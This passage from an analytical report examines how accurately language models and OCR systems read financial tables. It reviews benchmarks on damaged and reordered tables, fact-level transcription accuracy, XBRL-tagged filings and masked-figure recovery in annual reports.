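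Pointing out a table's errors to a model does not guarantee a right answer either. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini on tables with missing, implausible or inconsistent values. Marking every relevant error made little clear difference. With code available, the models scored 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher on tables that human reviewers had repaired than on marked ones. A stronger model might make better use of the marks.

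Zhang and colleagues also found that errors were easier to miss near the top of a table. They compared tables that differed only in the order of their rows. When GPT-5 Mini inspected these tables without code, it found all the relevant faulty rows in 43.9% of cases when those rows were near the top and in 60.6% when they were near the bottom.

### Training models to repair tables

Dutta and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it, on a mixture of intact and damaged tables. The training answers all followed the same steps: inspect the table, flag and repair any fault, calculate, and give the result. The researchers included intact tables to teach the models that not every table needs repair.

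Accuracy on damaged tables rose from 18.48% to 23.26% for Qwen and from 30.43% to 39.13% for Gemma. Gemma's accuracy on intact tables rose much more, from 32.61% to 55.87%, so much of what Gemma learned was probably how to answer table questions in general.

The large changes in scores on single distortions rest on very few questions. Gemma went from 50% to 95% on stray characters and fell from 66.67% to 33.33% on vertical shifts. The reported percentages imply that the test contained only four questions with stray characters and six with vertical shifts, so the fall on vertical shifts amounts to two answers. The experiment shows that training can help small models somewhat, but it provides little evidence about which faults they learn to repair and none about whether the same training would improve a frontier model.

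### The same cells in a different order

Rows or columns can also be reordered without damaging any cells, but whether this preserves the meaning depends on the table. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* that items can trade places freely only within the same level of a hierarchy. On the invented sheet, cash and inventory could swap rows, but property could not move up between them because it would then look like a current asset.

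The order of cells in a table affects a language model even where it should not matter, because the model reads the table as a string of text. The model's attention mechanism, which sets how strongly each earlier piece of text influences the next piece of the answer, is sensitive to position. When a balance sheet is converted to a string, the 2024 cash figure comes right before the word "Receivables" only because the cash row ends where the receivables row begins.

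Swapping two columns changes the string for every row, whereas swapping two rows moves two strings without changing their contents. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Power of Order* that this is a reason why models usually perform worse with reordered columns than with reordered rows.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly identified the sports competition with the highest average attendance in the original table but failed after the table was reordered. Its attention to the cell with the correct competition fell by more than a factor of four, while its attention across the artificial boundaries between rows increased. This is a single example, but it fits the explanation.

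*MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 25 table tasks, tested GPT-5, GPT-5-Chat, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on shuffled tables. Shuffling columns lowered performance more than shuffling rows, and shuffling both lowered it most. The researchers kept the three leftmost columns in place because these often identify the record, so the drop did not come from moving the row labels. They also found that the leading models had become less sensitive to whether a table was in Markdown, CSV or JSON, so changing the file format is unlikely to fix the sensitivity to order.

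#### Searching for the worst order

Some row and column orders are much worse for a model than others, and a random shuffle may miss them. Dong and colleagues developed Adversarial Table Permutation to find them. A reordered version of a table *T* is *PTQ*, where *P* and *Q* are grids of zeros and ones that assign each row and column a new position. Even a table with eight rows of data and eight columns has about 1.6 billion possible orders, too many to try.

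The method therefore allows fractions in the grids at first, so a row can be partly in one position and partly in another. It gradually adjusts these fractions to make the correct answer less probable, then rounds them to the nearest real ordering. This requires access to the model's internals. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, the researchers instead used an evolutionary search, which keeps the most harmful orderings it finds and varies them.

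One of their test sets, TAT-QA, uses tables from financial reports. Gemini 2.5 rated how well each answer agrees with the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1, so the scores below are not percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Original | Rows reversed | Columns reversed | Both shuffled at random | Worst order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
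| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The worst orders are a stress test, since nobody would publish accounts arranged to confuse a particular model. The random shuffles are more informative, but they probably also overstate the problem for financial tables. Dong and colleagues removed questions that depend on order, such as those about the first row, and found no such questions in TAT-QA, but this check doesn't establish that the tables can be shuffled without changing their meaning. A shuffle can separate "Current assets" from the items below it or move a total away from the rows it adds up. The method also keeps only the top row fixed, so a second header row could end up among the data, and the column of labels can move too.

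#### Giving the model the structure separately

If models misread tables because the tables have been turned into strings, one remedy is to also give the model the structure in another form. *RoTA* (Zeng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate program that links each cell to its row and column. The program summarises the cells, rows and columns in three learned inputs, which the language model receives before the usual text. TAMO, an earlier method by Li and colleagues, summarised all of this in one input.

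With LLaMA2-7B as the language model, RoTA scored 65.37% on questions about table structure, and TAMO scored 59.87%. Shuffling both rows and columns in the text lowered the scores to 57.27% for RoTA and 53.27% for TAMO, a slightly larger drop for RoTA. RoTA gave the same answer before and after the shuffle in only 55% of cases, even though the separate structural inputs had not changed.

In this test, shuffling rows and shuffling columns did almost equal harm, with scores of 60.13% and 60.27%. The row result is hard to interpret because many questions identify a row by its number, which may refer to a different row after a shuffle. Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024) found in an older study, *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, that rows mattered more. Larger models' average score on Wikipedia tables fell from 36% to 30% after a row swap, but only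 to 35% after a column swap. Columns seem to be the greater weakness in the newer models, but the result depends on the questions and on which columns stay in place.

RoTA also needs a language model that accepts extra learned inputs, which rules out commercial services that take only text and images. A firm that uses such a service can at least test for the weakness by swapping the two year columns, together with their headings. The balance sheet remains valid, since some companies print the latest year on the left and others on the right. If the answer for 2025 inventory changes from 240 to 255 after the swap, the model was relying on the column's position instead of its heading.

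## Turning page images into text without changing a figure

Dutta and colleagues damaged tables that were already text. When a balance sheet is a scan or photograph, converting it to text can also change the figures, and a language model that receives only the text cannot check them against the page.

FinCriticalED, a benchmark by He and colleagues, measures what share of marked facts a system preserves when it converts page images to text. The best of the 13 systems tested preserved 97.23% and the worst 65.68%. The usual OCR scores poorly predicted which systems would do well.

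### Counting facts instead of words

The researchers posted the benchmark in November 2025 and expanded it in 2026 to 859 pages from US regulatory filings and tax forms. Four annotators marked 9,481 facts of five types: numbers, dates and periods, monetary units (such as "$" or "thousands"), names of reporting entities, and financial concepts (mostly line-item labels). Each system had to convert an image of a page into HTML, the format of web pages, which records the rows and columns of a table.

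Fact accuracy is the share of annotated facts that a system preserves. The more common measure, ROUGE-1, is the word overlap between the output and the correct text.

Suppose a page has 500 words and 10 marked facts, and a system turns "(1,200)" into "1,200". One word in 500 has changed, so word overlap falls from 100% to 99.8%. With ROUGE programs that discard punctuation before comparing, word overlap stays at 100%. Fact accuracy drops to 90%, because one of the ten facts now has the opposite sign.

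### What the overlap scores hid

These are the results for ten of the systems, in per cent:

| System | Word overlap | Numbers | Monetary units | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.84 | 98.59 | 97.06 | 97.23 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 98.00 | 97.77 | 97.65 | 96.92 |
| GLM-OCR | 95.10 | 93.24 | 88.89 | 96.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.81 | 97.24 | 97.65 | 96.74 |
| MinerU2.5 | 95.71 | 98.76 | 54.05 | 94.64 |
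| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.12 | 87.72 | 86.14 | 89.70 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 92.90 | 82.63 | 82.83 | 86.19 |
| GPT-5 | 91.81 | 66.83 | 92.35 | 81.65 |
| GPT-4o | 90.40 | 59.56 | 81.92 | 71.68 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 83.49 | 52.65 | 64.71 | 65.68 |

Qwen3.5-397B beat Llama-4-Maverick by 0.12 points on word overlap but trailed it by 7.22 points on facts. Anyone who chose between them by overlap would have picked the worse system for accounts. (The project's web page gives Llama's fact accuracy as 96.48%, which would make the gap 6.78 points.)

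MinerU2.5 had the best score of all 13 systems on numbers and the worst on monetary units. An example on the project's web page shows it dropping dollar signs. This may do little harm in a report that uses a single currency. But the annotators also counted words like "thousands" and "millions" as monetary units, and dropping one of those can cause a scale error. The published score does not separate missing currency signs from missing scale words.

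*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes to remedy this kind of averaging by requiring a system to pass a separate threshold for each critical type of error, such as wrong amounts, signs or periods. A high score elsewhere could not make up for a failure. The paper is a framework without experiments, but it includes a useful caution that a system can make no errors in a test and still have an error rate above zero. If a system copies 300 figures correctly and errors are independent, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

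GPT-5 scored low for a different reason. It left out 24.0% of the marked numbers, often because its HTML stopped partway through the page, which is easier to notice than a changed digit. Raising the limit on output length did not fix this. If missing facts count as wrong, as the definition of fact accuracy implies, only about 9% of the numbers were present but incorrect.

That calculation is in some doubt because the printed scoring instructions divide by the number of facts found in the output, not the number marked. One published example reports 90% accuracy on a page with 23 marked facts, but no whole number of correct facts out of 23 gives 90%. If the main results also used facts found as the denominator, a third of the numbers GPT-5 returned were wrong. But He and colleagues attribute its low score partly to missing output, which better fits the published definition, where the denominator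 is the number of facts marked.

A system with high accuracy per fact can also make errors on many pages. Financial experts reviewed 306 transcribed pages from six of the systems. Llama-4-Maverick, which preserved about 97% of all facts in the main test, got at least one marked fact wrong on 15.7% of pages. The rate was 23.5% for MinerU2.5 and 58.0% for GPT-5.

The invented balance sheet has 20 amounts. If errors were independent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its 98.59% accuracy on numbers, would have about a 75% chance of copying all 20 correctly. The real chance is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster on difficult pages. In the experts' review, the hardest pages combined tables with running text, while simple pages with only a table were generally easier. This suggests that the notes to the accounts may be harder to transcribe than the balance sheet.

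These scores may not hold for balance sheets, because only 44 of the 859 pages are formal financial statements. Another 637 are legal documents with embedded financial tables. All the images are also clean, since the researchers produced them from web pages at high resolution instead of scanning paper.

GPT-4o did most of the judging. To check its judgments, a human expert graded 45 outputs from three systems. GPT-4o and the expert agreed on every fact in 95% of documents, after the researchers had repeatedly refined GPT-4o's instructions. If the researchers used the same 45 outputs to refine those instructions, agreement on new documents may be lower.

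### Garbled words and plausible words

The experts found that DeepSeek-OCR and MinerU2.5, which specialise in OCR, repeatedly made errors such as writing "transfessor" or "transforor" for "transferor". A spelling checker would catch these, and a firm could correct many of them with a fixed rule.

When two sentences began alike, GPT-4o and Gemma-3n-E4B sometimes finished the second with the ending of the first. In a table describing two classes of securities, GPT-4o changed the row label "Certificate rate" to "Interest rate", probably because the next row was labelled "Interest paid". In the same table it changed $21,429,000 to $21,829,000.

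Garbling is easy to spot in words but not in digits, because a garbled number usually still looks like a plausible amount.

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 models released up to September 2026. One of them, the specialized OCR model GLM-OCR, changed a shipping document's total from USD 426,370.00 to USD 420,370.00. The document also spelled out the amount in words, which GLM-OCR copied correctly, and only that repetition exposed the error. Few balance sheets spell out their amounts, but their totals can provide a similar check.

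### When expectation overrides the image

Models that generate text use the surrounding words to help identify unclear ones. This often works but can produce text that the image does not support. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, studied this on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Most were typewritten reports, and the images came from noisy black-and-white microfilm.

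Under one definition, an error is a hallucination if the output is linguistically plausible but the image contradicts it or gives no evidence for it. So mistaking a blurred "e" for a "c" is an ordinary recognition error, while adding a fitting word that is not on the page is a hallucination.

The vision-language models did well on the usual measure, character error rate, which is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct a transcript, as a share of the correct text's length. On the median page, it was 1.72% for Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode and 5.74% for DocTR, the best of the traditional OCR systems. But Qwen failed badly on a few pages despite being very accurate on most, so its *mean* error rate was 11.17%, slightly worse than DocTR's 10.23%.

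One region of a page was so damaged that no text could be recovered. The models were prompted to mark unreadable text as illegible and not to invent anything, but most filled the region with plausible words. Different models wrote different words, which suggests that the words came from what each model had learned about language rather than from traces in the image.

The models also changed clearly legible names. They replaced one person or country with another and added names to lists. These errors barely affect the character error rate, but they matter a great deal in an archive used to investigate human rights abuses.

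The study did not measure errors in financial figures, and its Spanish reports look nothing like balance sheets. Relying on context could still cause errors in accounts, perhaps more severe ones. Context often narrows a blurred word to one or two candidates, but almost any amount can follow "Inventory". A model that uses context to read a blurred amount can get the format and rough size right while having little basis for the digits.

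Unusual wording can trigger the same behaviour even when the print is clear. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced words in a sentence with ones that made no sense there. DeepSeek-OCR read "Squeaker" as "Square" and "rebound" as "rebroadcast".

*Reading or Guessing?* (2026), a study of Ancient Greek editions, uses a more systematic version of this test. The researchers scramble the letters or word order before they create the page image, so the scrambled text is the correct answer and a model that repairs it is guessing. A firm could adapt this for accounts by changing one digit on a test page so that the total no longer adds up. If a system returns the original digit, it has corrected the accounts instead of copying them.

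Current models also convert poor images less accurately. The comparison of 58 models used three versions of each page: a clean image, one with simulated damage, and one put through a real process such as printing and photographing. Between the clean and real-process versions, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 82.99 to 75.27 out of 100, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 74.15 to 61.59, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's from 79.97 to 75.73. These scores combine text, tables and mathematical formulas, so they do not measure how often figures were wrong.

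In one example from that comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro read revenue growth of +11% as 112% on an unevenly lit image of a hotel's dashboard, although the figure was clearly readable. It read the figure correctly in the other two versions of the page. Comparing a system's results on two differently processed images of a page might catch some errors like this, but not those that occur in both.

*SAVIOR* (2026) argues that invoices, statements and compliance forms contain visual elements that are rare in the data used to train most OCR and vision-language models. *FinixDoc* (2026) says that public benchmarks include few camera photographs and few very large tables, though firms have to process both.

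### Right numbers beside the wrong labels

A transcript can contain every figure on the page and still have some in the wrong rows or columns. FinCriticalED, like the word-recovery score on the DeepForm forms, is not well suited to detecting this. Its experts saw Llama models copy values correctly but put them under the wrong column header. But its judge is instructed to count an exact match as correct even if the surrounding text differs, and to consider context only when the same value appears more than once, so two swapped figures would probably both count as correct.

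In *LEDGER*, Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues (2026) converted 4,999 corporate annual reports to text with DeepSeek-OCR-2. Fifteen annotators then compared about 1,150 of the extracted tables with the original pages, checking both the digits and the position of the figures. The annotators found the numbers nearly perfect but judged only 81.5% of the tables to be correctly aligned. The rest include tables they were unsure about. Complex tables had the most alignment problems.

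The annotators were fairly consistent. Three of them graded each table in a subset of 273, and all three agreed on 87.2% of those tables.

In FinCriticalED, the same OCR model preserved only 82.63% of the numbers. That seems to conflict with "nearly perfect", but the two results may be closer than they look. The tests used different pages and counted different things. LEDGER's annotators saw only tables that the system had detected, so a table it missed entirely could not lower the result. FinCriticalED covers whole pages and, by its published definition, counts every missing number as an error. Moslonka and colleagues also give no percentage for the accuracy of the numbers, which makes the results harder to compare.

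The alignment result is the more worrying of the two for a balance sheet, because a language model given a misaligned transcript may report the wrong figure even if it follows the rows and columns perfectly.

Qian, Bai and colleagues at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group found in a preliminary analysis that alignment errors in complex tables were concentrated in the last few rows and columns (*LingDT-VL-OCR*, 2026). On many balance sheets, those rows contain the equity figures and the final total, and the last column contains the earlier year. The researchers responded by training their model with a reward for reproducing the table's grid exactly, in addition to one for overall similarity.

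Their system also joins the pieces of a table split across pages if they have the same number of columns and only page headers and footers separate them. It drops the second piece's column headings if they repeat the first's, and keeps them if they differ. Without this step, a balance sheet whose second page does not repeat the years becomes two tables, and the liabilities end up in columns with no dates.

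## Five thousand annual reports read as text, web pages and tagged data

XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) is a reporting format that attaches a date and a unit to every figure, so neither depends on a heading elsewhere on the page. In *Can AI be trusted with financial data?*, Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos gave a language model a random sample of 5,000 US annual reports from 2014 to 2023 as plain text, as HTML and as XBRL. The model's error rate was 18.24% with plain text, 15.75% with HTML and 9.19% with XBRL. Most of the improvement with XBRL came from the near disappearance of scale errors.

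### What a tag contains

An XBRL file has a separate entry for each figure. The entry for inventory on the invented balance sheet would look roughly like this:

```
INVENTED EXAMPLE, simplified

<InventoryNet context="c-1" unit="USD">240000</InventoryNet>

c-1 = Example Company, at 31 December 2025
```

The concept "InventoryNet" comes from a shared dictionary called a taxonomy. A company that labels the line "Merchandise" can use the same concept, so the label matters less. The context gives the company and the date, so the model does not have to count columns to find the year.

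Markelevich attributed the disappearance of scale errors to the rule that XBRL amounts must be in "raw dollars". An amount shown as 240 on a balance sheet in thousands appears as 240000 in the XBRL file, so the model doesn't have to find and apply a multiplier.

The SEC (2026) dates the US requirement to 2009, when it adopted rules for operating companies to provide their financial statement information in XBRL.

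### Error rates in the three formats

The researchers asked for 26 accounting measures from the balance sheet, income statement, cash flow statement and notes, and compared the answers with values from commercial databases. Markelevich (2025) reports the error rates for each part of the report and the rates of scale errors. The overall error rates come from Lugo (2026), *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*. The last column is the overall error rate minus the scale error rate.

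| Format | All measures | Main statements | Notes | Scale errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 18.24% | 16.99% | 29.19% | 8.16% | 10.08% |
| HTML | 15.75% | 14.70% | 28.45% | 5.81% | 9.94% |
| XBRL | 9.19% | 9.46% | 7.37% | 0.11% | 9.08% |

Markelevich describes the model only as "an untrained LLM", presumably a general model with no extra training on financial accounts. The team later reran the analysis on a newer version of Google's Gemini, so the original model was probably a Gemini too. The original dates from mid-2025 at the latest.

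Switching from plain text to XBRL cut the rate of scale errors by about 8 percentage points, but the rate of other errors by only about 1 point. These differences are approximate because the two accounts of the study appeared about nine months apart, and the analysis may have changed in between. Markelevich also says that about half of all errors were scale errors, while these rates imply 45% for plain text and 37% for HTML. Still, the table gives little reason to expect tags to stop a model from choosing the wrong line item.

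The notes may be an exception. For measures from the notes, such as current income tax expense, the model's error rate was 29.19% with plain text. With XBRL it was 7.37%, slightly lower than on the main statements. A likely reason is that figures deep in the notes are hard to find in running text, while XBRL tags them like any other figure. But if the overall error rates are weighted averages of those for the notes and the main statements, only about a tenth of the answers concerned the notes. That would be two or three of the 26 measures, too few to show that tags help this much with notes in general.

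Lugo reports that hallucinated (fabricated) figures stayed below 2% when the model had the filing. The other errors were misreadings of figures the company had disclosed. If the hallucination and error rates count the same answers, misreadings made up at least 16 of the 18 percentage points of error with plain text, and at least 7 of the 9 with XBRL.

### What the remaining 9% may consist of

Some of the remaining errors may come from commercial databases rather than the model. These databases rearrange companies' figures into standard items so that users can compare companies, and the result can differ from what a company filed. *Lost in standardization* finds that such discrepancies in Compustat, a database that accounting researchers often use, are large enough to affect research conclusions.

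*Processing as-filed data for matching with Compustat* treats current debt as the sum of short-term borrowings and the part of long-term debt and leases that falls due within a year. If a company lists 60 of short-term borrowings and, on another line, 20 of long-term debt due within a year, a database that uses this broader definition records 80. A model that answers 60 when asked for short-term debt has copied a real line correctly, but a grader who relies on the database will mark the answer wrong. Databases also contain mistakes, and the textbook chapter *Financial statements* shows discrepancies visible within Compustat itself.

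Disagreements of this kind would affect all three formats about equally, and the "other errors" column barely varies between them. The comparison between formats is therefore less open to this objection than the error rates themselves. The model may have misread far fewer than 9% of the tagged figures. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of the supposed errors against the filings.

Other errors are probably real, because a model can still choose the wrong tag. Björn Fastabend, who heads the XBRL unit at the German financial regulator BaFin, built a tool that let a language model query three years of tagged data from 100 large US companies. *When AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Fastabend, 2026) reports that the model gave five different answers in five attempts when asked whether any companies had increased their revenue in 2024 while their net income fell. The values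 in the answers were all in the database, but the SEC's taxonomy has 80 concepts related to revenue, and the model chose among them differently each time.

Fastabend then added a program that selects the concept before the model answers. Repeated questions now gave the same result, but a program that always picks the wrong revenue concept would be just as consistent. Fastabend, who has no background in finance, could not say whether the result was correct.

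A model can also choose the right concept but the wrong context, which is the tagged-data equivalent of reading the wrong column. A large company's filing has many contexts, because every date, period and business segment needs its own. FinLLM Leaderboard's *XBRL Analytics* describes a failed attempt to calculate Coca-Cola's return on assets for 2023, in which a model used context "c-31" where it needed "c-1". This single example does not show how common the error is.

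The tags are also a source of error. Du, Huddart and Jiang, who extract financial statement data from XBRL filings for other researchers, warn that their data may contain errors because companies' tagging practices vary and change.

A planned experiment could separate some of these causes. XBRL US's *XBRL MCP* (2026) outlines a comparison in which a model would get data from XBRL, Compustat or PDF files through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside data. The experiment would repeat each question and tally which related concepts the model confuses, to measure the problem Fastabend met. XBRL US promotes the format and has already said it expects XBRL to do best, so an independent test would be more convincing.

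### Larger companies and a newer model

The model made more mistakes with companies that were larger, had more business segments, operated in more regions or had more complex accounts. Markelevich told Lugo that users would probably care most about the large companies.

The reference values may also account for part of this pattern. *Lost in standardization* finds larger gaps between Compustat and the filings for companies with complex reporting, so even a model that read every filing correctly would appear to make more mistakes on those companies. Differences in definition rarely cause scale errors, where a figure is off by a factor of exactly a thousand. If those errors also rise with complexity, the model is probably misreading complex filings more often.

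The newer Gemini made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML filings, when the team reran the analysis on it. Markelevich concluded that newer models are not necessarily better. Lugo's article does not give the size of the change, and comparing two versions of one model is weak evidence about progress in general. Still, the result gives companies a reason to repeat their own tests, using the file format they work with, before they replace a model.

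### Swiss annual reports pasted from PDF

An earlier study tested models on PDFs without tags, which many analysts have to work with. In *Assessing Large Language Models Used for Extracting Table Information*, Balsiger, Dimmler and colleagues (2024) collected the 2022 annual reports of large Swiss companies. They copied the balance sheet and income statement pages, plus the pages before and after, and pasted the text without its layout into ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard. Three reports were copy-protected, which left 43.

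The table shows how many of the 43 answers to each question were right, wrong only in scale, or wrong in some other way. EBIT means earnings before interest and taxes.

| Question | ChatGPT-4: right | Wrong scale | Otherwise wrong | Bard: right | Wrong scale | Otherwise wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 41 | 2 | 0 | 26 | 7 | 10 |
| Total assets | 39 | 2 | 2 | 27 | 12 | 4 |
| Current liabilities | 36 | 2 | 5 | 24 | 11 | 8 |
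| Total equity | 38 | 1 | 4 | 26 | 12 | 5 |
| EBIT | 19 | 1 | 23 | 15 | 3 | 25 |
| Gross profit | 27 | 1 | 15 | 13 | 3 | 27 |

ChatGPT-4 answered 89.5% of the balance sheet questions correctly but only 53.5% of those about the income statement. Balsiger and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the income statement's less standardised terms. Banks, for example, do not report a gross profit. Both chatbots also had trouble with companies whose financial year does not match the calendar year.

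Of the 57 scale errors, 55 were answers a thousand times too small. Thirteen companies reported in thousands, and at least one chatbot got the scale wrong for 11 of them. The chatbots usually returned the printed number as if it were in single francs or dollars. The researchers pasted whole pages, so the text probably included the words "in thousands" and the chatbots failed to apply them.

A chatbot that got the scale wrong usually did so for the whole table, so the totals still added up. The same happens when a model copies a whole column from the wrong year. Comparing the figures with last year's from another source would expose the error.

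Fabrication was much more common than in the American study, at least for Bard. Fourteen reports had no inventory figure, and Bard supplied a number for ten of them. ChatGPT-4 never made this mistake with inventory, but it was less reliable on the income statement. In 34 cases the report did not give the EBIT or gross profit the researchers asked for. ChatGPT-4 recognised this in 18 cases and Bard in 3. Some of the other answers may not have been fabrications, since Balsiger and colleagues say that the chatbots sometimes calculated a missing figure.

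The studies' results probably differ because of the questions as well as the models. Farr and colleagues needed a database value to grade each answer against, so they may have asked about few items that were missing from a filing. If so, their rate of under 2% applies to figures that exist, and a firm that asks the same 26 questions about banks, insurers and manufacturers should expect more invented answers.

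The two chatbots date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers also found the right pages for them. In a newer test of annual reports, described in the University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025), models were good at interpreting information but poor at finding it. A system that has to search the whole report could therefore do worse than the Swiss results suggest, even with a better model.

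### When there are no tags

According to Markelevich, XBRL data is available for US public companies, investment managers, banks and utilities, and for many companies in other countries. But a lender to a private company often receives only a PDF or a spreadsheet, and many foreign companies don't have to tag their accounts. These untagged documents are also the most likely to have an unfamiliar layout.

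A system may fail to use tags even when a filing includes them. XBRL International's *Beyond the hype* reports that the AI search tool Perplexity appeared to read only the text and HTML tables of US filings. Tauriello (2026), an executive at XBRL US, writes that AI systems are getting better at finding structured data. A user who wants the benefit of tags should still check which version of the filing the model received.

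Companies have long complained about the cost of tagging, and some now ask whether AI makes tags unnecessary. In Thomson Reuters' *As AI Advances, XBRL Faces Fresh Questions Over Cost and Value*, Yin Luo of Wolfe Research argues that tags let investors retrieve exact figures without relying on AI to interpret long passages. Joe Holmes, chief accounting officer of Thermo Fisher Scientific, says people were already asking a year earlier whether XBRL had become "old tech". The results from the 5,000 reports support Luo's point about accuracy, though most of the measured advantage would disappear if models reliably scaled figures marked "in thousands".

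A firm without tagged data could try to get the same benefit by having a program convert the figures to full amounts before the model sees them, so that 240 becomes 240,000, though none of these studies tested this. The program would have to find the label that states the scale and handle any exceptions. Logitech's accounts, one of the two sets for which both chatbots in the Swiss test got the scale wrong, are "in thousands, except per share amounts". Multiplying every number on the page by 1,000 would turn earnings of $2 per share into $2,000.

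## Looking up a figure and calculating with it

Suppose an analyst wants the ratio of long-term debt to equity on the invented balance sheet at the end of 2025. The answer is 420 divided by 510, or 0.82. A model that mistakenly uses the 2024 equity makes a lookup error and gets 0.87. A model that finds the right figures but divides equity by debt makes a calculation error and gets 1.21. None of these ratios appears on the sheet, so the analyst can't catch either error by searching the page for the answer.

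A program can do the division correctly if it is given the right figures, so it matters whether models make their errors in looking up figures or in calculating with them. On two benchmarks that include both tasks, FAITH (2025) and FinSheet-Bench (2026), the leading models got more than 90% of simple lookups right. The three best models on FinSheet-Bench got only a third of the hardest calculations right, but the test doesn't show how many of those failures began with a wrong figure.

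### Restoring a figure in the company's own commentary

US annual reports include a section in which management comments on the year's results. For FAITH, Zhang and colleagues masked one figure at a time in these sections and asked models to recover it from the section's tables. For the invented company, a masked sentence might be "Inventory fell to ___ at the end of 2025". The correct answer is the figure the company reported, so nobody has to write questions by hand.

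The model also receives the neighbouring sentences, the sentence that introduces each table, and a hint about the type of value. Without the hint, "revenue increased by" could be followed by either a percentage or an amount. The main split, the larger of the two test sets, has 2,406 masked figures from 453 companies in the S&P 500, with an average of 19 tables per company. These tables come from the commentary rather than the balance sheet, but the model still has to find the right row, period and scale.

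There are four types of task. The examples below are invented, and the scores are percentages of correct answers on the main split:

| Type | Masked figure in an invented sentence | Items | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | Inventory was *$240,000* | 1,606 | 97.0 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| Comparative: one item across periods or categories | Inventory fell by *5.9%* | 635 | 82.6 | 94.0 | 90.4 | 40.9 |
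| Bivariate: two items | Long-term debt was *82%* of equity | 135 | 94.1 | 96.3 | 77.8 | 53.3 |
| Multivariate: three or more items, or several steps | Liabilities less cash were *112%* of equity | 10 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| All | | 2,406 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 89.2 | 37.0 |

Each model classified its own reasoning, and the most common label among the models that answered correctly became the item's type. The four types add up to 2,386 items. The other 20 probably have no type because no model got them right.

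#### The matching rule

The scoring program has to accept "$1,230 million" when the report gives "$1.23 billion". It converts both figures to full amounts, finds the last non-zero digit of each, and rounds both to the coarser precision. An answer of $1,234 million therefore also counts as correct. Units such as the dollar sign must match too.

This rule is too loose for round numbers. The invented company's property was $500,000 in 2025 and $520,000 in 2024. The last non-zero digit of 500,000 is in the hundred thousands, so the program would round 520,000 to 500,000 and accept the wrong year's figure. It would make the same mistake with total assets of $1,200,000 and $1,180,000.

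#### The answerability filter

The tables do not support every figure in the commentary. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each figure could be answered from the tables, and kept only those that all three accepted. In an earlier test on 1,124 figures from nine companies, which financial experts had already labelled, all three models accepted 287, and the experts had labelled 276 of those as answerable. If the main split has the same error rate, about 4% of its items have no answer in the tables, and Claude's score of 95.6% is close to the highest a careful reader could expect.

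The three models used for filtering are also among the 16 tested. The filter removes items that one of them marked as unanswerable, including some it would have got wrong, which gives these three an advantage over the other 13. The advantage may be small, since the three averaged 92.6% on the nine-company set, where experts chose the items, and 92.2% on the main split. This is only a rough check because the two sets cover different companies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may also remove the hardest items for every model.

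#### What the scores show

Gemini 2.5 Pro got more numbers right than Claude Sonnet 4 (97.8% against 95.8%), but it came second overall because its units were wrong or missing more often. For a database that already records the currency, Gemini may have been the better choice.

One of Claude's scores must be a misprint, since its results by type imply about 92% overall, not the reported 95.6%. The wrong score is probably the 82.6% for comparative calculations, because the overall score is consistent with Claude's separate scores for numbers and units.

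Accepting answers that were wrong only in scale would raise Llama-3.3-70B's score from 37.0% to 57.7%. (The paper describes the 37.0% as accuracy on values, but its results table gives 40.9% for that.) Scale errors affected about a fifth of the model's answers, compared with 8% in the test on plain-text annual reports described above. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored higher, at 47.5%. The larger model's unit score was 95.3% on the nine-company set but 42.5% on the main split, so the format of its answers may have contributed to its low score.

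The multivariate scores mean very little because each item is worth ten percentage points. Gemini's 90% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 55% to nearly 100%. GPT-4.1-mini beat the larger GPT-4.1 by seven correct answers to three, which is hard to take as a sign of better reasoning. Yet the paper's introduction reports error rates of 10–20% for leading models on multi-step reasoning. On the main split, those rates represent one wrong answer from Gemini and two from Claude.

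Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as reasoning gets more complex. The larger categories support this for GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Llama-3.3-70B did better on bivariate calculations than on lookups. This may be because many of the bivariate answers are ratios. If both figures are in thousands, the thousands cancel out, so a model that ignores the scale still gets the right ratio.

Large US companies' filings are also among the most familiar kinds of financial document. The reports date from 2024 and the models from 2024 and 2025, so some models may have been trained on the masked sentences. The models would probably score lower on an unfamiliar layout. All the models in the table now have successors, which can be tested with code from the project's web page, *FAITH Hallucination Benchmark* (2025).

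### The price of Mohawk Commons

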